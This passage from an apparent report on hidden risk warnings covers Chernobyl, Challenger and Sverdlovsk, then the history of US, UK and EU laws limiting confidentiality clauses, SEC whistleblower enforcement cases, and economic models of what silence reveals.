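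The secrecy probably caused additional deaths. According to Dawn, the military did not notify the civilian authorities, and hospitals heard only that they should expect some infectious disease. Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. Many victims were still well then, since symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure and in one fatal case took 43 days. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But they also searched vehicles for uninspected meat, and posters warned residents about meat, although it was not the source of their infections. If doctors had known the laboratory's location and the wind direction, they could have offered antibiotics to everyone in the cloud's path.

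In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, said the KGB had admitted that military work had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He was the region's Communist Party chief when it happened.

### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

Early on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the button to shut down the Unit 4 reactor. Within seconds, a power surge destroyed the reactor. Its designers had learned in 1983 that pressing the button could briefly increase the reactor's power, but nobody had made sure the operators understood this. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected fallout.

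The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, wrote it to correct the group's 1986 report. The group attached the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who may have been inclined to side with the staff.

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators slow this chain reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, the cooling water also absorbed neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Other effects limited this feedback at normal power but could fail to at low power.

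The rods added a second problem. Each one had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, and it kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, so that lowering the rod had a bigger effect on the reaction. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully. As it started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived.

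The danger depended on how many rods were fully raised. Operators had a related figure, the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the control remaining in the core as an equivalent number of rods. Below 26 they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut down the reactor. Researchers calculated after the accident that with a margin of seven, the emergency system would speed up the reaction during its first eight seconds of operation.

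### The warnings of 1975 and 1983

An accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity on 30 November 1975. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Yet by May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the design, was arguing that RBMKs needed an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the experts who examined the matter in 1976 understood that the design was to blame, but that the people running other RBMKs never learned the real causes. The operators received the new limits on the margin without the reason for them.

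In late 1983 engineers starting up new RBMKs at Ignalina in Lithuania and in Unit 4 at Chernobyl observed the rod effect in experiments. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown from half power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Engineers proposed better rods and an interim limit on how many could be fully raised. In 1984 the chief design organisation told all RBMK plants that it intended to set the limit at 150. It never set the limit, and nobody changed the operating procedures. IAEA advisers concluded that people had apparently forgotten the matter, widely believing that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

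The notice makes it harder to call the rod effect a secret, but it only announced a plan, and no one explained the hazard to the operators as a result. The proposed limit was also inadequate, because it would have allowed a margin of three to five rods.

In April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 wanted to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps during a power cut. They planned to run the reactor at no less than 700 megawatts of heat, but shortly after midnight its power unexpectedly fell to about 30. They raised control rods to recover, steadied the power at 200 megawatts and went ahead. A calculation made afterwards at another plant put the reactivity margin at that point at the equivalent of about eight control rods. The operators had no instrument that showed the margin directly and relied on a computer about 50 metres from the control desk,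 which took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

The test began at 1.23 a.m., and for 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that required action. The operator then pressed the button, but Shteynberg's commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast.

The operating procedures treated the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that no RBMK document mentioned that a low margin made the protection system dangerous. A court had sentenced him to ten years in prison over the accident, so he had reason to blame the manuals. But the international advisers, who had accepted much of the case against the operators in 1986, now agreed that the operators had not known of the danger. An operator who broke the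 rule would have expected the reactor to be awkward to control but still possible to shut down.

It is less certain how well the designers understood the danger. Shteynberg's commission wrote in one passage that they had realised its full extent, but in another that they had never calculated the consequences and did not understand that a disaster could follow. The second account fits their inadequate limit better. They knew of a dangerous effect but seem to have underestimated it. Still, operators could have acted on what the designers knew, for instance by keeping more rods partly lowered. The official story about Leningrad is a clearer case of concealment, because experts in the responsible ministry were discussing a different cause.

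### Blaming the operators

The evidence of concealment after the Chernobyl explosion is stronger. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who headed a Kurchatov Institute group on RBMK safety, told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core had caused the accident, not the operators. Volkov wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. Aleksandrov had a conflict of interest because his institute was responsible for the reactor. In June he chaired two meetings that attributed the accident entirely to staff errors.

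In August, Soviet scientists told the IAEA's experts in Vienna that the cause was an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations. They did not mention the rod effect. They also accused the operators of breaking a ban on running below 700 megawatts, although no such ban had existed. Western nuclear professionals endorsed the emphasis on human error, according to a later account in Nuclear Engineering International. Yet within six weeks of the accident, Soviet engineers had announced measures to keep most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and raise the minimum margin from 15 to 30, which suggests that disobedient staff were not the only problem. Foreign analysts found that the Soviet explanation did not fully account for the surge and publicly suggested the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

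INSAG-7 still faulted the operators. They had run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for hours on 25 April and did so again during the test. They had also changed the test plan on the spot, which the advisers called the most reprehensible failing of the staff. It is also uncertain whether the rods started the surge. The institute that designed the reactor argued that their effect was too small without some further disturbance, such as failing pumps. The advisers thought the rods had probably contributed decisively, but considered it inexcusable either way to have left the fault uncorrected. They also criticised the staff for letting the cooling water get too close to boiling. Dyatlov replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the rules permitted this and that such conditions were unavoidable. He wrote that if a reactor could explode in those conditions, the only answer was to prohibit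 its operation.

### Challenger and structural secrecy

Three months before Chernobyl, on 28 January 1986, the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they stiffened in the cold.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had warned his managers in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued on a conference call with NASA against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The senior NASA officials who gave final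 approval never heard about the disagreement.

The engineers were right, but they presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on launches after which the seals showed damage, and because some of those took place in warm weather, the link with cold looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also included the launches without seal damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 19°C or warmer. Thiokol and NASA had these figures before the fatal launch, but nobody had put them together.

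In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions, procedures and reporting lines keep people from knowing or understanding a danger, even when nobody intends to hide it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and the higher levels worked from shorter summaries. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had judged the damage acceptable each time. To an official reading the summary, specialists seemed to have already settled the problem.

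Boisjoly put more blame on individuals, and believed that Thiokol's managers had given in to pressure from their biggest customer. That pressure explains why the managers overruled their engineers that night. It is compatible with Vaughan's account, which explains why the officials above them had no reason to ask. Under the definition used for asbestos, the managers who knew of the objection and failed to pass it on withheld a warning, even if they believed the launch was safe. The incomplete summaries of earlier years are harder to call concealment, because no one person knew enough to withhold the whole danger.

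### Looking for a pattern in disasters

*Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (Chernov and Sornette, 2016) examines about 25 disasters, including Challenger, Chernobyl and the Vajont dam in Italy. In October 1963, a landslide into the Vajont reservoir raised a wave that killed at least 1,921 people. The dam's operators had known for years that the slope was moving.

*Averting Disaster Before It Strikes* (Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) reviewed this research and reported more than 30 factors that stop clear and accurate information about risk from moving within or between organisations. These factors recur across countries and historical periods. *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission* (Chernov, Sornette and colleagues, 2022) found that one factor was present in 18 of 20 disasters, including the Great Chinese Famine and a faulty cargo door on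 the DC-10 airliner. This is evidence that warnings can disappear without Soviet censorship.

It is much weaker evidence that any of these factors predicts a disaster, because the researchers chose cases that had ended in one. To measure a factor's predictive value, they would also need to know how often it occurs where nothing goes wrong:

> change in the odds of disaster = share of disasters with the factor ÷ share of uneventful cases with the factor

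If staff were afraid to report bad news in 90 per cent of disasters, and also in 90 per cent of organisations that never had one, their fear would not help predict disaster. If the second figure were 30 per cent, fear would triple the odds of disaster, but a one-in-a-thousand risk would still rise only to about three in a thousand. Chernobyl has a partial comparison group in the other RBMK reactors, which had the same faulty rods and uninformative manuals but did not explode.

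Investigators also search harder after a disaster. They read every memo and question every engineer, so they find ignored warnings that may be just as common in the files of a safe plant. Thiokol's engineers made a similar mistake when they concentrated on the flights with damaged seals. Chernov and Sornette's book includes a chapter on successful risk management, but examples of success solve the problem only if researchers search them equally hard for the same factors.

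## How the law began to void silence clauses, 1986 to 2024

When Jeffrey Wigand signed his lifetime confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson in 1993, few American laws limited what a private employer could make an employee promise. The earliest limits dealt with fraud against the government and nuclear plant safety. Congress and the agencies added more after later scandals, usually by allowing employees to report to one authority while leaving the rest of the contract in force.

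### Fraud, nuclear safety and government secrets

In the mid-1980s the press reported that defence contractors were overcharging the Pentagon, in one case billing $435 for a hammer. Congress responded in 1986 by strengthening the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that lets a private person sue a fraudulent contractor on the government's behalf. The amendments offered that person up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. They also entitled employees who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay.

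The amendments did not mention releases, so courts had to decide whether an employee could sign away the right to sue. Michael Green, a former employee of the aircraft maker Northrop, signed a release and then sued the company. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the release. The government had not known about the fraud Green alleged, and the judges reasoned that enforcing the release would remove his incentive to reveal it. Two years later the same court enforced a release against another contractor's employee because the government had already investigated his allegations.

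Joseph Macktal, an electrician who had worked on the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, settled a retaliation claim against his employer, Brown & Root, for $35,000 in 1987. In return he promised not to testify voluntarily when nuclear regulators considered the plant's licence. The Secretary of Labor struck out that promise in 1989. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned any employment agreement that would discourage a worker from giving it information. The ban covers information about potential violations and "other matters" within the commission's responsibilities, so a worker can raise a concern without having found a broken rule.

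During the 1980s the Reagan administration also had federal employees with security clearances sign an agreement not to disclose "classifiable" information, a term vague enough to include facts that nobody had classified. Congress cut off money for enforcing the agreement in December 1987 and repeated similar restrictions in later spending laws, until the 2012 wording on federal NDAs made the principle permanent. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 passed unanimously. The Act made it easier for federal employees to prove retaliation but did nothing for the staff of private companies.

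### From Enron to Rule 21F-17

Sherron Watkins, a vice-president of the energy company Enron, warned its chairman in August 2001 that accounting scandals could destroy the company. Within days a lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron went bankrupt that December. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

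The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, barred employment agreements from waiving those rights. It also set up a reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Informants whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money. Sayidali and colleagues observe that Congress wrote both laws in response to a crisis and that neither was fully adequate at first. One weakness of Dodd-Frank emerged in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on older laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

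In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 to protect people's direct access to the agency. Under the rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Such actions include enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, except for agreements about certain information connected with a lawyer's representation of a client. The rule also allows SEC staff to talk to an organisation's directors, employees and agents without the consent of its lawyers, once those people have contacted the SEC.

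"No person" includes private companies, and "an individual" can be a customer or an investor as well as an employee. Since enforcement is only an example, asking someone to sign a clause can also count as an action that impedes. Nor does the rule require any intention to impede, as the law firm Allen Matkins points out in *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?*

The rule prohibits conduct but does not itself void a clause. A separate section of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. An employee who has signed a forbidden clause therefore has a strong argument that it can't stop her from contacting the SEC.

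### Penalties for clauses that nobody enforced

In April 2015, the SEC for the first time punished a company for the wording of a confidentiality agreement. The company was KBR, a Houston engineering firm descended from Macktal's employer. When KBR investigated complaints of misconduct, its investigators had witnesses sign a statement that barred them from discussing the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". Witnesses who did so could lose their jobs. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Brings Enforcement Proceeding Relating to Confidentiality Agreements That May Stifle Whistleblowers*, a court had already quoted almost identical wording in a False Claims Act case involving KBR.

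In its order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the SEC acknowledged that it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting SEC staff, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the statement. The SEC still found a breach, because the statement made employees ask the company's lawyers for permission or risk dismissal. KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to contact its American employees who had signed the statement since August 2011. The SEC's announcement (2015) referred to a "potential chilling effect".

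The case for the SEC acting before anyone enforces a clause is that successful deterrence leaves little evidence. An employee who reads a clause and decides not to call the SEC never appears in its files. The agency would probably find no victims whether the clause had deterred everybody or nobody. Its findings in such cases therefore don't show how much reporting a clause prevented.

The SEC has also applied its rule against impeding whistleblowers to agreements that waive whistleblower rewards, even though such waivers don't restrict speech. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, let departing employees take part in government investigations but had them waive "the right to recover money damages" (quoted in The National Law Review, *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company*). The SEC (2023) objected that the waiver discouraged reports, because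 rewards exist to encourage people to come forward. Monolith paid $225,000, although the SEC had found no attempt to enforce the waiver and the company had revised its agreement after investigators contacted it (Holland & Knight, 2023). The case confirmed that the rule covers private companies, which mattered when whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million later that month. The SEC (2023) found that from at least 2011 the firm had forbidden new employees to disclose confidential information to outsiders without permission, unless a law or court order required it. Its definition of "confidential" covered anything learned at work that could reasonably be expected to damage the firm. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to declare that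 they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Someone who had already complained had to either lie or refuse to sign, which would reveal her complaint and lose her the money. The property company CBRE had settled a case about a similar declaration ten days earlier, according to Cooley's *SEC Focuses on Whistleblower Protections in Employee Separation Agreements* (2023).

In 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff to say they could speak to regulators without notifying the firm. It did not add similar wording to its employment agreements until 2019, or to its releases until 2023, after the SEC had begun to investigate. The email did not fix the problem in the contracts, and someone who joined after 2017 might never have seen it.

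In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over confidential releases that it had regularly asked retail clients to sign between March 2020 and July 2023, when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. According to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Broke Whistleblower Protection Rule, SEC Alleges* (2024), clients who signed gave up the right to sue the firm and agreed not to encourage anyone else to bring a case against it. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that clients could answer the agency's questions but could not contact it themselves. This exception was of little use when the SEC did not yet know what to ask. The firm had reported several of the disputes to FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, but Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024) says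 the SEC did not accept this as mitigation.

The SEC has continued to enforce the rule after a change of administration. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over a reward waiver that about 148 departing employees had signed. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) lists senior executives and finance and legal staff among them, people well placed to notice fraud. According to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), the company had removed the waiver from its templates before the SEC contacted it. The settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, and Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) puts the penalty at $1,000 per agreement. D. E. Shaw's penalty works out at about $25,000 per release, but a company with a serious secret might find either amount acceptable.

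All these companies settled without admitting the findings, so no judge tested the SEC's reasoning in their cases. However, Proskauer's *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors from Whistleblowing* reports a federal court ruling against Collectors Coffee, an auction business whose agreements barred investors from communicating with the SEC. Regulatory Oversight's conclusion that courts have yet to decide whether wording of this kind impedes whistleblowers is therefore slightly too strong. But Collectors Coffee had tried to enforce its agreements, so the ruling gives less support to penalties for a clause that a company has never tried to enforce.

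Some lawyers doubt that the SEC has the authority to go so far. Keith Paul Bishop raised the question in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* after seven more settlements. The part of Dodd-Frank behind the rule provides for rewards and forbids retaliation, but does not mention confidentiality agreements. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so a company that challenged the rule would now have a better chance of winning. It would also have to defend its silence clause in public, which may explain why most companies pay to settle.

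### Trade secrets, harassment and severance pay

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps an employee whose evidence is itself a trade secret and who wants to take it to an agency other than the SEC, a case Rule 21F-17 does not cover. Congress passed the Act mainly to help companies sue people who steal their secrets, but *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* draws attention to its exception for whistleblowers. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee may also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

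Employers must mention this immunity in any contract about confidential information that they sign or update after the Act. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee over a stolen secret, but can't recover its legal fees from her or the extra damages, up to twice the loss, that the Act allows for wilful theft. The immunity refers to liability under trade-secret law, so an employer may argue that it doesn't block a claim for breach of contract. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. An employee may also have to prove in court that she qualifies. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued a worker who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, and the judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because he didn't yet have the facts needed to establish immunity.

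The next federal limit came in response to sexual harassment. In 2017 women accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of sexual assault, and reporters discovered that settlements had kept earlier accusers quiet. The Speak Out Act of 2022 makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual assault or harassment, but only if the parties agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It therefore covers a clause that an employee signs on her first day, and would not have released Weinstein's accusers from the settlements they signed to resolve their disputes.

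California went further. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and employees may tell anyone about them. Any non-disparagement clause must include a statement of this right in substantially the words the state prescribes, and the employee must have at least five working days to consult a lawyer. Ifeoma Ozoma, the main campaigner for the law, had broken an NDA in 2020 to accuse the social media company Pinterest of discrimination. An older section of the state's Labor Code forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting suspected breaches of law to the government.

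The National Labor Relations Board protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023) it ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement that makes employees give up that right through broad silence clauses. A Michigan hospital had offered such an agreement to eleven employees it was laying off. A federal appeals court upheld the board's order against the hospital in 2024 but did not endorse the board's general rule. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The ruling was still in force at the end of that year, but new board members could reverse it. It does not cover supervisors, and a warning about danger to the public may have too little to do with working conditions to be protected.

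### Britain and the European Union

Campaigners won Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 by using inquiry findings that staff had known of dangers before several disasters. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains at the company had asked for a light to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the idea. Inquiries into the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, both in 1988, also found that workers had known of problems.

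The Act inserted section 43J into the Employment Rights Act 1996. This section voids any term in an employment contract or settlement in so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the term stays in force, so a clause that cannot stop a worker from telling a regulator may still stop her from telling a newspaper. Disclosures to her employer qualify for protection fairly easily, and those to a designated regulator qualify if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true. To be protected in telling a newspaper, she must usually meet further conditions, such as having already raised the matter with her employer or having reason to fear retaliation.

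Gary Walker, the former chief executive of a hospital trust in Lincolnshire, had accepted a settlement, reportedly worth about £500,000, with a confidentiality clause. In February 2013 he told the BBC about his concerns over patient safety, and the trust's lawyers warned him that he might have to repay the money. Section 43J, which had been in force for more than a decade, could have given Walker a defence if the trust had sued, but he would have had to risk the settlement to test that defence.

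The European Union's Directive 2019/1937 followed LuxLeaks, the Panama Papers and other scandals that insiders had exposed. Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights the directive grants. The directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. They may go to the public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

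The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, nuclear safety and public health. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules even if it complies with their wording, which helps an employee whose company has found a loophole. The directive helps less in fields that have no rules yet. Member states had until December 2021 to turn it into national law. Many were late, and in March 2025 the EU's highest court fined five of them.

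### Rewriting one clause

The combined effect of these rules is easiest to see in a single contract. Suppose that a private technology company in California offers a departing engineer severance pay if she signs this invented clause:

> The Employee shall never disclose to anyone any information learned at the Company, or say anything that could harm the Company. She shall obtain the Legal Department's consent before speaking to any public authority. She confirms that she has filed no complaint with any authority, and gives up any reward for information she supplies to one.

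Each part of it conflicts with at least one rule:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "any person any information" | There is no exception for the SEC, a fault it found in D. E. Shaw's contracts. California also protects her right to discuss unlawful acts at work. Without a notice about trade-secret immunity, the company loses some remedies against her. |
| "anything that could harm it" | California requires a statement that she may discuss unlawful acts. If she is not a supervisor, *McLaren Macomb* may make it illegal even to offer these words. |
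| "the Legal Department's consent" | The SEC penalised KBR for requiring permission. |
| "has filed no complaint" | D. E. Shaw and CBRE required the same declaration. |
| "gives up any reward" | Monolith and Foot Locker paid penalties for this waiver. |

The Speak Out Act would not help her if she were already in a dispute about harassment when she received this agreement. If she had signed the same words on joining the company, it would stop the company from using them to silence her about later harassment. In London, section 43J would void the clause only where it blocked a protected disclosure. A lawful American version could read:

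> The Employee shall keep the Company's trade secrets and confidential technical and commercial information private. Nothing in this Agreement prevents her from reporting a possible breach of law to any public authority, answering its questions, giving evidence or accepting a reward. She may do any of these things without the Company's permission and without telling it. She may discuss unlawful acts in the workplace with anyone, and may discuss pay and working conditions. Trade-secret law does not make her liable for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or in a court filing under seal.

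The second and third sentences resemble the carve-out that KBR adopted after its settlement. The company can still protect its source code and customer list, and has lost only the ability to keep the authorities from learning about possible crimes. To keep a non-disparagement clause, a company would need to narrow it and add the statement California requires.

### Dangers that broke no law

Now suppose the engineer has found a fault in the company's product that could kill thousands of people, but no regulation forbids selling the product. The rewritten clause permits her to report "a possible breach of law", and she can't identify one. The 2016 Act's immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't protect her either, because it also requires a suspected violation. California's rules on reports to the government have the same limit. The company could sue her for telling a federal agency about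 the fault, even though its contract complies with every rule the SEC and the state enforce.

The protections for nuclear workers, federal employees and British workers would not help her. In 2022 New York extended protection to private employees who warn of such dangers, but in 2024 most other private employees in the United States still had no equivalent protection.

They could try to report the danger as a breach of some other law. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the SEC internal research on the harm the company's services could do. She argued that Facebook had misled its investors about that harm, which made her warning a matter of securities law and so within the SEC's remit. The same approach would work for the engineer only if her company had misled investors about its product's safety. If it had told them about the fault, she would have nothing to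 report to the SEC.

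## What research has found about silence and about whistleblowers

If no law protects the engineer who found a deadly fault that breaks no law, she may keep quiet and hope outsiders notice how little her company publishes about safety. Economists have worked out when an audience can infer bad news from silence. Other researchers have measured what employees reveal once the law weakens their silence clauses, and what discourages them from reporting.

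### When silence gives a firm away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a firm gains nothing by hiding bad news from a sceptical audience. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. Every firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for safer products. If all firms kept quiet, customers would assume the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would publish its score. Customers would then assume that the remaining silent firms averaged 0.25, so firms above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes it one firm at a time. The best firm discloses, which makes silence look worse for the second best, and so on.

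The argument fails if the audience doesn't know whether the firm has measured anything. James Fischer, the New Jersey asbestos worker, could have read a missing warning as bad news only if he knew that someone had studied the dust. Dye (1985) analysed this uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. A firm that has run no tests has nothing to publish and can't prove that it has nothing. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, a firm with bad enough results can then stay silent and look like a firm that has no results.

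How bad the results must be depends on the probability, *p*, that the audience gives to the firm having measured its safety. Call the cut-off *t*, so that a firm with a score below *t* stays silent. The silent firms then include all those that measured nothing, whose average safety is 0.5, and those that measured a score below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. An audience that understands this will estimate a silent firm's safety as the weighted average:

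> estimate = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so its score, *t*, must equal the estimate. Putting *t* on the left-hand side and rearranging gives:

> p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

> t = √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)]

If *p* is 0.5, the square root is 0.707 and the cut-off is 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or 0.414. An example with 1,000 firms confirms this. Five hundred have measured nothing and average 0.5. Of the other 500, about 207 score below 0.414 and average 0.207. Together, these 707 silent firms average 0.414, as the audience assumes.

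| Probability that the firm has measured | Cut-off for silence | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 90% |

As the audience becomes surer that the firm has tested, fewer firms benefit from hiding a result, and silence becomes stronger evidence against those that do. When the audience is certain, the cut-off falls to zero, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result. The uncertainty also harms honest firms. A firm that never tested has an average safety of 0.5, but if the audience thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it tested, they treat its safety as 0.414 because they can't distinguish it from firms that are hiding results.

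A company that wants to hide a test result therefore gains by hiding the test as well. If an employee could tell the public only that the test took place, and this raised the probability the public assigned to that from 0.5 to 0.9, every firm scoring between 0.240 and 0.414 would do better to publish its result.

The same reasoning applies to what outsiders infer from the silence of staff. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a product is dangerous, and an 80 per cent chance that someone would speak up if it were. When nobody speaks, the outsider should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If the outsider knows that everyone has signed an effective silence clause, the lack of complaints is no evidence of safety and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If the agreement's existence is itself kept secret, as it was with OpenAI's exit agreements, the outsider will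 still arrive at 5 per cent, because the staff appear to have nothing to report.

Real firms probably hide more than Dye's model predicts. His paper concerned information that changes a firm's share price without changing its future earnings, whereas news of a deadly fault can bring lawsuits and lost sales. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* also covers a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure is costly. If publishing costs a firm 0.1 on the same scale, it will stay silent about any result below 0.2, even when everyone knows it has tested. Both models also assume that whatever a firm publishes is true, but the tobacco companies' statements were false.

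Audiences also infer less from silence than the models predict. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Dye's reasoning to job seekers. A shrewd applicant might be suspicious of an employer with few good reviews and no bad ones. But employees may not care to post reviews, and the paper cites research in which people often failed to work out what silence implied.

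### How many employees have signed

The most cited estimate is that NDAs cover 57 per cent of American workers and that 88 per cent of firms use them for at least some staff. It comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who surveyed 33,000 workers and 1,800 firms. The workers were visitors to Payscale, a website that estimates people's earnings, so they may not be typical. Many workers may also not remember what they signed. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, break the figure down by industry, from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services. HR Dive reported a lower figure, about 45 per cent, from research by Pennsylvania State University and Lift Our Voices, a group that campaigns on NDAs.

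The legal scholars Hrdy and Seaman collected employment contracts from federal trade-secret lawsuits. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) reports that 97 per cent of these contracts went beyond trade secrets to cover anything the employer considered confidential, and 40 per cent made no exception even for public knowledge or the employee's general skills. Nearly all lasted indefinitely. Employers who sue over secrets may write stricter contracts than most, so these percentages probably don't apply to all non-disclosure agreements.

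In 2024, the Clayman Institute, a gender research centre at Stanford University, published accounts from 23 employees. According to deHaan and colleagues, the institute found that people often obeyed broad non-disclosure agreements because they feared a lawsuit, losing severance or having trouble finding other work. These accounts can explain why people comply, but there are too few of them to estimate how many people do.

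### What employees revealed when states weakened NDAs

California, New Jersey and Illinois gave researchers a chance to measure the effect of silence clauses. Laws that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020 stopped employers there from using such clauses in employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, although New Jersey's covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. Sockin and colleagues examined about 3.65 million reviews that employees had posted between 2015 and 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers from one to five stars. (They count non-disparagement clauses as NDAs, as do Holstead and colleagues.)

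To separate the laws' effect from that of other measures against harassment that the states passed at the same time, Sockin and colleagues compared how reviews changed, within the same state, in industries where NDAs are common and industries where they are rare. They then subtracted the corresponding difference in states without such laws, to remove nationwide industry trends. The estimated effect was a drop of 0.27 stars for an industry in which every worker had an NDA. About 60 per cent of workers had one in the average industry, so its rating fell by 0.27 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, which is 4.7 per cent of the average rating of 3.48.

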